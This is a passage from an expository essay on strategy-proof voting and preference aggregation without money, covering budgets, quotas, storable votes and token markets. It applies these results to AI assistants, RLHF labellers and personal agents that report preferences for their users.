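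McLennan's theorem covers only rules that ask for rankings, so it does not show what voters could report about intensity under the same beliefs. It is also consistent with the restaurant example, where the designer fits the rule to one known distribution. The theorem instead requires a single rule to keep voters honest whatever distribution they have in mind.

### Preferences with only two levels

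A group can also escape the impossibility theorems if its members' preferences are simple enough. Suppose each person divides the alternatives into acceptable and unacceptable ones and is indifferent among the alternatives within each group. Under approval voting, each person then does best by approving all the acceptable alternatives and no others. Withdrawing approval from an acceptable alternative or approving an unacceptable one can help an unacceptable alternative win, but it can never improve the result for that person.

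An approval ballot then records a person's entire normalised utility, which is 1 for acceptable alternatives and 0 for the rest. The winner has the highest possible total of normalised utilities, so the group loses nothing through strategic voting. But the ballot records no degrees of preference, and somebody who would be mildly annoyed by an unacceptable alternative has as much influence as somebody who would be devastated.

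The result depends on voters being completely indifferent between options at the same level. Someone who finds both A and B acceptable but slightly prefers A may have a reason to withdraw approval from B if the two are close rivals.

Another common restriction is that preferences are single-peaked, which makes sense when the alternatives lie along a line, such as levels of a tax. Each person has a favourite level and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2016), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, combine this with a condition that keeps people's preferences in a consistent order along the line. They find that the truthful rule with the highest expected total utility is a series of votes in which each level has its own majority threshold. The designer sets the thresholds from expected utilities, as in the pool example, and voters do not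 report how strong their preferences are.

### A minimum gap between utilities

Hylland's theorem no longer holds if unequal utilities must differ by at least some amount η. Dutta and colleagues show this with a rule for two people and three alternatives:

- If both people have the same favourite, it wins.
- If their rankings are exactly opposed and both value the middle alternative at 0.5 or more, it wins with a small probability *q*, and their favourites share the rest equally.
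- In all other cases, a coin toss decides between their favourites.

The danger, as in the earlier compromise rule, is that someone will present their favourite as the compromise. To do so, they have to name their second choice as their favourite, which costs them at least η whenever that alternative wins in place of their true favourite. The lie never pays if

*q* ≤ η/(1 + η).

With a minimum gap of 1/4, the compromise can have at most a 20% chance. The limit falls to about 11% with a gap of 1/8 and about 0.1% with a gap of 1/1024.

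The rule uses reported intensity, but very little of it. Each person's reported utility for the compromise determines whether it has any chance of being chosen, but reports of 0.5 and 0.75 have the same effect.

Dutta and colleagues then prove that for any sequence of strategy-proof and unanimous rules for ever smaller gaps, there is a random dictatorship whose probabilities match the limit of the sequence for every set of preferences where that limit exists. Their proof fixes the preferences possible under one gap and lets the gap keep shrinking. The limiting rule is still strategy-proof and unanimous for those preferences, and extending it to all the finer gaps restores the conditions of Hylland's theorem.

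They could not determine in general how much probability a truthful rule can give a compromise for a given gap, and they suspect that few such rules exist with four or more alternatives. The assumption is also hard to guarantee in practice. On a ballot with whole-number scores from 0 to 10, unequal reported utilities differ by at least a tenth of the scale, but the theorem requires this of the voters' true utilities.

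### Voters who strongly favour their first choice

Lederer asks which voters would remain honest under rules that are less random than random dictatorship. One such rule chooses an alternative with certainty if all but at most *k* voters rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship with each voter equally likely to be picked.

Suppose there are 100 voters and *k* is 10. Of the other 99 voters, 89 rank A first and 10 rank C first. The last voter values B at 1, A at *u* and C at 0, where *u* is between 0 and 1. If this voter votes honestly, A has an 89% chance of winning, C has 10% and B has 1%. If the voter ranks A first instead, A wins for certain. The voter then loses 0.01(1 − *u*) in expected value from replacing B's 1% chance with A, and gains 0.1*u* from replacing C's 10% chance with A. Honesty is at least as good for the voter only if *u* is no more than 1/11.

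In general, the rule keeps a voter honest in every situation if the gap between their first and second choices is at least *k* times the gap between their second and last choices. When *k* is large, few voters are likely to meet this condition.

Lederer's other rule avoids this dependence on *k*. It chooses an alternative if more than half of the voters rank it first, and otherwise draws one with equal probability from all those that at least one voter ranks first. A voter has no reason to lie if their second choice is worth no more than the average of all the alternatives. With three alternatives, this means the second choice's normalised utility is at most 0.5. Lederer also proves that no equally decisive rule can keep many more kinds of voters honest if it uses only the number of voters who place each alternative at each rank.

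Both rules take only rankings. How strongly voters prefer their first choice determines whether they have a reason to be honest, but it does not affect the outcome.

A rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is harder to make truthful. With three alternatives, Lederer finds a truthful rule if every voter values their second choice exactly halfway between the other two. The rule chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws one of the three at random. With four or more alternatives, no such rule exists, even if the gaps in value between first choice, second choice and so on are known and the same for every voter.

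Truthful rules also cannot be much more decisive than random dictatorship when voters may be almost indifferent between their top two alternatives. If 80 out of 100 voters rank A first, random dictatorship gives A an 80% chance. A truthful rule cannot guarantee A more than an 82% chance if it must also work for voters whose top two choices differ by only 1% of the gap between their second and third choices, and must never choose an alternative when everyone prefers another.

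## Fixed budgets spread over several decisions

A group that makes several decisions can require people to give something up for influence without using money. It gives each person a fixed budget of votes or points, and whatever someone uses on one decision is no longer available for the others. People then get their way on one decision by giving up influence over others, rather than by giving up money as they did under the Clarke rule.

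### One flag each

Suppose Ann and Bob disagree on two issues. Winning the first is worth 9 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and these values are reversed for the second. If a coin toss settles each issue, Ann and Bob each expect 5 across the two issues, for a combined 10.

Now suppose each of them secretly flags one issue. If they flag different issues, each wins the one they flagged. If they flag the same issue, a coin toss settles each issue. When Ann flags the first issue and Bob the second, they get 9 each, or 18 in total. The table shows what Ann can expect from each choice.

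| | Ann flags the first issue | Ann flags the second issue |
|---|---|---|
| Bob flags the first issue | 5 (coin tosses) | 1 (she wins the second) |
| Bob flags the second issue | 9 (she wins the first) | 5 (coin tosses) |

Ann does better by 4 if she flags the issue she cares about more, whatever Bob does. In general, if her two values are *x* and *y*, with *x* larger, honest flagging is better by (*x* − *y*)/2 in both rows, so the rule is strategy-proof.

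The rule picks an outcome that is nobody's favourite, since Ann and Bob would each rather win both issues. This does not contradict Hylland's theorem, because the theorem assumes that people may have any preferences over the four possible outcomes. Here, Ann always ranks winning both issues first, Bob always ranks that outcome last, and the value of winning both is the sum of the two separate values. Under the earlier compromise rule, Ann gained by passing off her favourite as a compromise, which she cannot do here because everyone knows that she wants to win both issues.

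A larger budget would not let Ann and Bob express more about their preferences. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009), in *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict*, study two people with opposed views who each distribute the same number of votes over several issues. Whoever puts more votes on an issue wins it, and a coin toss breaks ties. With two issues, a person who outvotes their opponent on one must be outvoted on the second, so either each person wins one issue or both issues tie. Each person then does best to put all their votes on the issue they value more, which only flags which issue that is. If one person values the issues at 50 and 550 and the other values them at 250 and 350, both back the second issue, and the coin tosses give them an expected total of 600. They would get 800 if the first person won the second issue and the other person won the first.

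### What a budget cannot show

Suppose instead that both issues are worth 9 to Ann and 1 to Bob. The total would be highest, at 18, if Ann won both. Under the flagging rule, she can expect 9 whichever issue she flags, and Bob can expect 1, so the expected total is 10. The group could not tell from their ballots which of them has more at stake.

The scale argument also applies to a series of decisions. Hortala-Vallve (2007), in *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions*, proves that a strategy-proof rule for any finite number of yes-or-no decisions can use only the proportions between a person's values, so it must treat values of 9 and 9 the same as 1 and 1. The proof also shows that giving each person one perfectly divisible point to distribute over the decisions can reproduce any such rule.

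One such rule divides each person's values by a common number so that their squares add up to 1. Values of 9 and 1 become about 0.994 and 0.110, with a minus sign for a proposal the person opposes. With *n* people, each proposal passes with probability

1/2 + (sum of everyone's rescaled values)/(2*n*).

Honest reports are best for the same reason as under Feige and Tennenholtz's spherical rule. In the first example, Ann and Bob would each win their more important issue about 72% of the time, for an expected value of about 6.8 each. This is less than they would get from flagging but more than from coin tosses.

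### Quadratic voting with free credits

Quadratic voting applies a similar budget to ordinary vote counts. Casting *v* votes on an issue takes *v*² credits, so a person with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 on each of four. In a large electorate, each extra vote on an issue adds about the same small chance of changing the result. If every vote took the same number of credits, people would do best to use them all on the issue where that chance multiplied by their stake was largest. Under the squared rule, each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, so they do better to spread their votes in proportion to this product. The votes then match a person's relative stakes only if all the issues are equally likely to be close.

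How people spend free credits depends on what else the credits can buy. If the credits are worthless after the ballot, everyone has reason to spend them all, and a ballot with a single issue becomes a majority vote. If people can save credits for later ballots, voting today leaves them less influence over the issues they expect to come up later. If they can exchange credits for cash, the credits become a side payment and can reveal who cares more, subject to the same distortions from wealth as the Clarke rule.

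When unspent budget is worthless, a person who cares less about an issue can even end up casting more votes on it than a person who cares more. Someone who cares desperately about four issues can cast only 5 votes on each, while someone who cares mildly about one of them and not at all about the rest can cast 10 on that one.

### When people agree on some of the issues

Ann and Bob disagreed on every issue. If people might agree on an issue, the group will want to adopt the option they all prefer, and this gives people a new way to lie.

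Suppose Ann wants two proposals to pass. The first is worth 1 to her and the second is worth 9. Bob also wants the first to pass, which is worth 9 to him, but he wants the second to fail, which is worth 1 to him. The group passes the first proposal because both support it, and tosses a coin to decide the second. Ann's expected value is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5.

If Ann pretends to oppose the first proposal, she and Bob appear to disagree on both, so the flagging rule applies. Bob flags the first proposal and Ann flags the second. Bob wins the first, so it passes, as Ann secretly wanted. Ann wins the second in return for this false concession and ends up with 10.

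Hortala-Vallve proves that no change to the rule can solve this problem in general. If a strategy-proof rule for a finite number of linked decisions always adopts a unanimous preference on any of them, it cannot respond to strength of preference at all. Majority voting on each issue separately is one such rule. The rule with squares, which does respond to strength of preference, violates the unanimity condition. If Ann and Bob both support two proposals and value the first at 9 and the second at 1, the second passes only about 56% of the time.

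The published version, *Inefficiencies on linking decisions* (Hortala-Vallve, 2009), specifies that the result depends on an unrestricted range of preferences. A group can avoid it if its members always disagree, as two parties to a dispute might, or if the group requires only that honesty be the best strategy on average.

### A quota on strong reports

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, require only that honesty be the best strategy on average, and show how much a group can then achieve if it makes many similar decisions. One of their examples uses the same preferences as Schmitz and Tröger's, with two people who each value B over A by −2, −1, 1 or 2. The two people would like to choose the alternative with the higher total value and toss a coin if the totals are equal. This fails in a single decision because everyone would claim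 a 2 or a −2.

Suppose the same two people face 100 decisions like this, with new values each time. Each person must report −2 on 25 of them, −1 on 25, 1 on 25 and 2 on 25. The rule then treats the reports as true values. A person gets their way 87.5% of the time when they make a strong report (−2 or 2) and 62.5% of the time when they make a mild one (−1 or 1). With a majority vote and a coin toss for ties, they would get their way 75% of the time in both cases.

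To exaggerate their preference on a decision they care about mildly, a person has to understate their preference on another. If they care strongly about that second decision, they gain a one-in-four chance of something worth 1 and lose a one-in-four chance of something worth 2. This assumes they have no special information about what the other person will report on either decision.

The general argument applies to any rule that is efficient before people learn their preferences, meaning that no other rule would raise someone's expected utility without lowering anyone else's. If one person shuffles their reports among the decisions, they still make each report as often as before, so everyone else does just as well on average. If the shuffling helped that person, a rule that built it in would make them better off and nobody worse off, so the original rule would not have been efficient.

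The quota forces some lies. Someone who feels strongly about 58 of the 100 decisions has to understate their preference on at least 8 of them. But as the number of decisions grows, the true frequencies come closer to the expected ones. With 100 decisions, the number of strong preferences typically differs from the expected 50 by about 5, or 5% of the decisions. With 10,000, it typically differs from the expected 5,000 by about 50, or 0.5%. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the share of forced lies and the resulting loss compared with the ideal rule shrink at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of decisions.

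One forced lie can lead to others. A teacher who has one more A student than a grading curve allows might turn an A into a B, which leaves one B too many, and then turn a B into a C. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that the original paper had set too tight a limit on the number of lies. The theorem holds with a looser limit, and the share of lies still approaches zero.

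The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Each person's preferences are independent of other people's and from one decision to the next.
- The utilities from separate decisions simply add up.
- The designer knows how often each person will have each possible preference.
- If the decisions come one after another, people are patient enough to care about the later ones.

Jackson and Sonnenschein describe the gain as a trade among one person's decisions. Ann cannot use her reports to show that she cares more than Bob about everything, because the quota fixes how many strong reports she makes. The designer would have to know in advance whether she does, as with the neighbours' weighted votes.

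### When the quota is wrong

A regulator might limit how many of a doctor's patients can receive opioids, so that a doctor who prescribes them too freely has to save them for those who need them most. Suppose the doctor must prescribe them to exactly 30 of 100 patients. If 40 need the drug, 10 go without, and if only 25 need it, 5 receive it needlessly. The regulator cannot tell from the doctor's requests whether this doctor has unusually sick patients or just likes to prescribe opioids.

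Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculate how much harm such mismatches can do. If a doctor prescribes one of three drugs to each of 200 patients under a correctly estimated quota, on average at most 10% of patients will get the wrong drug. If there are many patients but the quota underestimates the need for one drug by one percentage point, fewer than 2% will get the wrong drug. No other rule without payments can guarantee smaller errors for every possible set of cases.

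Quotas are also less sensitive to beliefs than many rules that are truthful only on average. Whatever participants think about each other, they know that everyone's reports must fit the quotas. For a broad class of beliefs, Ball and Kattwinkel find an equilibrium in which participants' reports depend only on their own preferences and the results come close to the intended ones.

They also prove that quotas on a large number of similar decisions can approximate a rule if and only if payments could make that rule truthful in a single decision. A rule qualifies if no set of people with different preferences could gain in total by passing their outcomes around in a circle. In this sense quotas can fully replace money, but unlike the Clarke rule, they require an estimate of how often people will have strong preferences.

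### Storable votes

A committee can use a budget without estimating anyone's preferences. *Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) proposes that members receive one vote per meeting and may save it for later. The proposal came from concerns about the European Union, where a country may want more influence over decisions that threaten its fundamental interests.

Suppose two members meet twice, and each member's strength of preference is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Whatever the other does, each member does best at the first meeting to vote if their strength is above 0.5 and otherwise to save the vote. Each then gets their way at that meeting 87.5% of the time when they care a lot and 62.5% of the time when they don't, the same percentages as in Jackson and Sonnenschein's example. Casella proves that two members always gain on average compared with ordinary voting, however many meetings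 there are.

With three or five members and only two meetings, storable votes can do worse than ordinary voting. If only one of three members saves their vote at the first meeting, that member has two votes at the second and the others have one each. Nobody has a reason to save votes at the last meeting, so the member with two votes can use both to force a coin toss against the other two, even on a decision that member barely cares about. Casella's analysis suggests that storable votes usually bring gains if the committee is large enough, if extreme preferences are not too common, or if there are enough meetings.

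*An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested the idea with 182 students at two Californian universities. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each member had one regular vote for each proposal and a stock of two or three bonus votes. A computer drew each member's value for each proposal at random from −100 to 100, and students earned money according to their values when the vote went their way.

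Casella and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0% meant choosing at random whenever members disagreed and 100% meant always choosing the side with the higher total value. Storable votes raised this score by an average of 38% over ordinary voting in groups of two and by 4% in groups of six, but lowered it by 3% in groups of three. These results closely matched the theory, although the students did not use the theoretically best thresholds. Nearly all of them consistently cast more votes when they cared more, which was enough to produce most of the gain.

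A chair who controls the order of proposals might be able to exploit such a system. In the laboratory experiments in *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control. Theory and Experiments*, this power made almost no difference because participants tended to use their bonus vote on the proposal they cared about most.

### Six votes for several disputes

Members of Casella's committees do not know which issues will come up later, but Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer showed participants all the issues at once. They ran nine sessions with 18 participants each at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. In each of 50 periods, participants were put in new pairs with opposed interests, and each distributed six votes over two, three or six issues. Each participant's values for the issues were multiples of 50 cents and added up to 600 cents.

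The table shows the share of the possible gain over coin tosses that the pairs achieved, and the share they would have achieved with the same values under three other patterns of voting.

| | 2 issues | 3 issues | 6 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' actual votes | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| Equilibrium votes | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Honest rankings, with each issue going to whoever ranks it higher | 74% | 84% | 93% |
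| Random votes, but never fewer on an issue with a higher value | 71% | 74% | 75% |

The large gains do not show that people reported their preferences honestly. A participant with values of 450, 100 and 50 does best to put all six votes on the first issue, although an honest division would put about a quarter of them on the other two. With two issues, the share of participants who played the best strategy rose from 47% to 83% over the first 15 periods, and voting in proportion to values became less common.

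The third row suggests that most of the gain comes from knowing how each person ranks the issues, and much less from knowing how far apart their values are. With six issues, honest rankings would have done better than the participants' actual votes. Each person's values always added up to 600, so the experiment could not test whether a budget works well when one person has more at stake overall than the other.

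### A token market for objects

Budgets can also help a group allocate objects, such as rooms in a student residence, when each person gets one. In 1979 Hylland and the economist Richard Zeckhauser proposed a market in which people use tokens to buy chances of getting each object. As Aziz and Brown (2020) describe it in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, everyone has the same budget of one token and reports a utility for each object. Each person's chances must add up to 100%. The rule looks for prices at which the chances bought for each object also add up to 100% when everyone buys the best set they can afford. A lottery then assigns the objects with these probabilities.

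Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy all rank the large room first, the medium room second and the small room last. Ann and Bob have utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0 for the three rooms, in that order, and Cy has 1, 0.9 and 0. Demand equals supply when the large room's price is 2 tokens, the medium room's is 1 and the small room's is 0. Ann and Bob each buy a 50% chance of the large room and take the small one otherwise. Cy buys the medium room for certain. The table compares this with random serial dictatorship, under which the three take turns choosing rooms in a random order.

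| | Expected utility in the token market | Expected utility when people choose in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Bob | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Cy | 0.90 | 0.63 |

All three do better in the market because it takes into account how close in value each person finds the medium and large rooms. It can't reflect who cares more about rooms overall, since everyone has the same budget. Nobody envies anyone else's chances, because everyone could have bought the same ones.

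But the reports also determine the prices, so someone may be able to lower a room's price by understating how much they want it. With many people, one report would usually have little effect on prices, but in a small group the effect can be large enough to make understating worthwhile. Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that, with three or more people and as many objects, no strategy-proof rule (one under which nobody can gain by misreporting) can both be efficient and give equal expected utility to people with identical preferences. Efficient here means that no other lottery would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

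Choosing in random order and the token market both treat people equally, so neither can be both strategy-proof and efficient. Random order is strategy-proof but inefficient, as in the case of the three rooms, while the token market is efficient but not strategy-proof. *Hybrid Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2013) examines lotteries between a strategy-proof rule and a more efficient one, which let a designer accept a limited temptation to lie in return for better results. The rules being combined take only rankings as input.

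Zhou's theorem assumes that people can have many different utilities. Aziz and Brown prove that if each person sorts the objects into only two levels, better and worse, no individual or group can gain by lying in the token market. They also show that prices then depend only on which objects each person puts in the better level, not on how much better the person says they are.

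## What the results rule out for an AI that weights people by reported intensity

An AI system that makes choices for many people could ask each of them how much they care, and give more weight to those who care more. The theorems rule this out as a reliable method if six premises hold:

- The system chooses one outcome that everyone shares.
- Three or more outcomes are possible.
- People can learn that their reports affect the outcome.
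- Nobody pays for influence, in money or in anything else they value outside the decision.
- People may have any preferences over the outcomes.
- Honesty must be each person's best policy whatever the others report.

Apart from ties, a truthful system then cannot respond to how strongly one person cares compared with another. If it must also pick an outcome whenever everyone ranks it first, then by Hylland's theorem, it cannot respond to the relative strengths of a single person's preferences either, and only random dictatorship remains.

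The theorems do not include the premise about learning, but they matter in practice only once someone notices that the system rewards exaggeration, which can take years. The table applies the premises to three designs.

| Premise | Importance ratings for a shared assistant | Feedback pooled in training | Personal agents reporting for their users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared outcome | True of joint decisions, but not of private replies | True if everyone gets the same model | True if the agents settle one matter for everybody |
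| Three or more outcomes | Usually true | True | Usually true |
| People can learn that reports count | True, because the assistant asks for ratings | Doubtful for hired labellers, more likely for users who rate replies | True, and the agent can work out how they count |
| Nobody pays for influence | True unless ratings come out of a budget | True if labellers' pay does not depend on their answers | True unless the agents can trade |
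| Any preference may occur | Sometimes too strong, for example for a room temperature | Too strong if preferences depend on a few separate features | Sometimes too strong |
| Honesty is always best | The designer decides whether to require it | The designer decides whether to require it | Harder to do without, because agents may find out what others will report |

### A shared assistant with 1,000 users

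Suppose an assistant serves an organisation of 1,000 people and has to schedule a weekly meeting for Monday or Wednesday. It asks each person which day they prefer and how much the choice matters to them, from 1 to 10, and adds up the ratings for each day. Nine hundred people answer honestly and give an average rating of 4. The other hundred, a tenth of the group, all answer 10, which gives them 1,000 of the 4,600 points, or about 22% of the weight.

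Of the nine hundred, 510 want Monday and 390 want Wednesday, with an average rating of 4 on both sides. The other hundred all want Wednesday, which wins by 2,560 points to 2,040. The assistant receives the same ratings whether or not the hundred really care that much. If they do, this is the result the designer wanted. If they care no more than their colleagues, honest ratings of 4 would have given Monday a win by 2,040 to 1,960.

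The Monday supporters can win the meeting back if 87 of those who honestly answered 4 change their rating to 10. Once everybody answers 10, Monday wins by 5,100 to 4,900, and the assistant is running a majority vote.

Ratings can be unreliable even when nobody is trying to influence the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of human judgements used to train language models. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If an assistant multiplies people's votes by such ratings, the errors in the ratings carry over into the total.

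### Giving everyone the same total weight

The assistant could rescale the reports so that everyone has the same weight. Monday then wins by 510 to 490, and the hundred gain nothing by answering 10. But if they did care more, the assistant now ignores that.

People may still misreport their second choices when everyone has equal weight. Suppose the meeting could also be on Friday, and the assistant asks everyone to score the three days, then normalises the scores. The 510 Monday supporters like Wednesday least, the 490 Wednesday supporters like Monday least, and everybody values Friday at 0.8.

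| | Monday | Wednesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 510 | 490 | 800 |
| Monday supporters score Friday at 0 | 510 | 490 | 392 |
| Wednesday supporters respond by scoring Friday at 1 | 510 | 490 | 490 |

If everyone scores the days honestly, Friday wins, and it is worth 0.8 to everyone. The Monday supporters can get their favourite day instead by hiding how much they like Friday, and the Wednesday supporters cannot prevent it. The lie works if 363 of the 510 Monday supporters tell it, and rescaling the scores does not reveal it.

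Some designs avoid the problem by not asking people how strongly they feel. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), each user of a shared assistant has a priority weight set from outside, and the assistant may not satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting one from a user with more authority. The paper leaves the general problem of combining preferences to future work. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of AI development, and want people to settle those weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Nobody can then raise their own weight by exaggerating to the assistant, but each group still has a reason to exaggerate to the council.

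### Strength of preference in training data

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which labellers compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A training method can infer strength of preference from how consistently a labeller chooses, even though labellers usually give no importance ratings. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, a labeller who values one response 1 unit more than another picks it 73% of the time, and one who values it 3 units more picks it 95% of the time. A labeller can therefore exaggerate by choosing more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to.

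Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers should ask about strength of preference directly. One model might correct a dangerous medical error on one prompt while another improves the style of two answers. The second model wins more comparisons, although the first model's improvement matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model from such comparisons alone. They also asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better response in more than 25,000 pairs, but collected no money. Models trained on these stated amounts predicted other stated amounts with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices.

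The impossibility theorems do not apply to this use of intensity, because Whitfill and Slocum treat labellers as judges of what the developer wants, not as people with a stake in the result. Labellers who wanted to steer the model could name any amount without paying anything. Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do, would stop a labeller from gaining influence by multiplying every amount by ten. But a labeller could still report zero on most prompts to make the remaining ones count for more.

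### How much harm one strategic labeller can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who do care which model results. A response's value to a labeller is a weighted sum of its features. Each labeller has their own weights, which are negative for features they dislike. The developer gives each labeller a fixed set of comparisons and estimates their weights from their choices. A dishonest labeller chooses as if they had different weights.

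In one example, two labellers judge two responses with two features, such as brevity and warmth. The first labeller gives brevity a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0, and the second does the reverse. Response A has 0.5 of each feature, while response B has 0.75 of brevity and no warmth. The method chooses the response with the higher estimated total value.

| First labeller's reported weights | Reported total for A | Reported total for B | Choice | True value to the first labeller |
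|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity 1, warmth 0 (honest) | 1.00 | 0.75 | A | 0.50 |
| Brevity 1, warmth −1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 |

The first labeller gains by claiming to dislike what the second one likes. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method designed to protect the worst-off labeller can be manipulated in the same way.

A second example shows how much a group can lose when one person misreports. Suppose that 100 labellers each give accuracy a weight of 0.01, one gives humour a weight of 1, and nobody cares about the number of footnotes. One response is highly accurate, with a total value of almost 1. The other has many footnotes and a trace of humour, with a total value of 0.01. If the humour lover claims to care only about footnotes, with a weight of 1, the second response narrowly wins on reported values. The humour lover gains 0.01, while the group's total value falls from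 almost 1 to 0.01.

This lie works because one labeller's report counts as much as a hundred others combined. If the developer rescaled every labeller's weights to the same total size, the accurate response would win easily. But the lie about warmth would still succeed, because the reported totals after rescaling would be 0.50 for A and 0.53 for B. Giving every labeller equal weight has the same limits here as equal weight had for the weekly meeting.

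### What a truthful training method can achieve

Kleine Buening and colleagues also state that, with *k* labellers, no method that makes honesty each labeller's best policy can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the highest possible total value. For methods that don't use chance, this follows from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose one of ten labellers is a dictator, meaning that their favourite response always wins. That response may be worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to the others, while a response the dictator likes almost as much is worth about 1 to all ten.

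The paper's proof for methods that use chance has a gap. It covers only dictatorships and rules confined to two responses, but Gibbard's theorem also allows other one-person rules, such as picking a labeller at random and tossing a coin to choose between that person's top two responses. In the paper's example, each labeller has a different favourite and all share a close second choice. The coin toss would select that second choice half the time and achieve about half of the best possible total.

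The limit still holds, because Lee's example of people with different favourites applies here too. If only one of the *k* labellers has much at stake, no truthful lottery can guarantee more than about 1/*k* of the best total.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues narrow the range of possible cases. They assume that the model can have more or less of any feature without changing the others. This would fail if, for example, more thorough answers were always longer. Their method then works as follows:

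1. Estimate each labeller's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights.
3. Choose the model that does best by these medians in the worst case that the margins of error allow.

With perfect estimates, taking the median weight on each feature is exactly strategy-proof. The model gets as much as possible of each feature whose median weight is positive, and as little as possible of each whose median is negative. If a labeller likes warmth but the median is negative, reporting a stronger preference for it cannot make the median positive, because the labeller's weight is already positive. The method is therefore a majority vote on each feature, and it is truthful because it ignores how strongly people feel.

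With real data, the estimates contain errors, so a labeller may gain a little by lying. The bound on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons from each labeller. The comparisons also have to be informative about every model that a lie might lead to, not just the best one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method approaches the highest total value as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, provided there are enough comparisons per labeller. But the proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average as labellers are added, which is reasonable if opinions are spread symmetrically. If 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3, the median stays at 1 and the average at −0.6, however many labellers there are. The method then follows the majority's mild preference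 despite the minority's stronger opposition.

### Counting votes on each query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that a response's value depends on weighted features. It describes a model by how often it chooses each of two possible responses to each query. The paper shows that a truthful method must in effect offer each participant a menu of possible models that only the other participants' reports can change, and deploy that participant's favourite from it. Eli's menu in the proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem worked the same way.

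One family of truthful methods holds a separate vote on each query. These methods record only which response each person prefers, and more support for a response never makes the model less likely to give it. Wojtowicz and colleagues deliberately discard the size of each preference so that nobody can gain by exaggerating it. Truthful methods other than random dictatorship are possible here because each person's total value for a model is a sum over queries, and the model can answer each query without affecting the others.

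They find that ordinary RLHF can belong to this family. If the training queries are typical of those the model receives in use, the trained model gives people the same value on average as a system that answers each query by picking a labeller at random and copying their choice. When labellers always pick the response they prefer, they have no reason to lie.

Labellers with weak preferences may choose less consistently than those with strong ones. But someone who prefers a response by 1 unit and honestly picks it 73% of the time could make the model more likely to give that response by picking it every time. If everybody does this, the labels become plain votes, much as range voting becomes approval voting.

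The result also depends on how the developer uses the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how their answers are combined. It cites research showing that learning an average score from people with different preferences amounts to a Borda count, which gives annotators a reason to misreport. A model that always gave the response with the highest such score would be open to the same manipulation as a Borda election. The paper's suggested remedies include voting rules that are harder to manipulate, as well as richer labels, but richer labels can also give a strategic annotator more to exaggerate.

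Ignoring the strength of preferences can greatly reduce total preference satisfaction. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total, for example when a few people feel very strongly and almost everyone else has a weak preference the other way. They found no such extreme conflict in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, where random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best total. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about the direction of their preferences and differed in strength. However, the researchers infer strength from how consistently people chose, so they could mistake a participant's carelessness for weak preferences.

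### Agents that report for their users

Most people do not calculate the best ballot, but a personal AI agent could do it for them. An agent that does everything it can for its user is like the clerk in the proof of the revelation principle. The user can give it an honest report, which it then exaggerates to the system that makes the decision.

In *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Chen, Huang and Luo (2025) model two people whose agents each report a position on a line. The group's decision is the midpoint of the two reports. Users choose how much to tell their agents, and the less they tell, the closer the report is to the population average. People with conflicting preferences reveal more than people who agree, because each wants to stop the other from moving the decision away from their own position. The model lets users withhold information but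 not lie. If they could lie, a user at 80 facing a report of 30 could move the decision from 55 to 65 by claiming to be at 100.

The evidence on whether current agents would do this is mixed. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had language models act for people in matching markets, such as those for jobs and school places. The models reported preferences truthfully much more often than human participants had in comparable experiments. But their honesty did not closely follow their incentives, since one strategy-proof procedure did not always produce more honesty than a procedure that is not strategy-proof. These markets also give each person a separate place instead of choosing one outcome for everyone.

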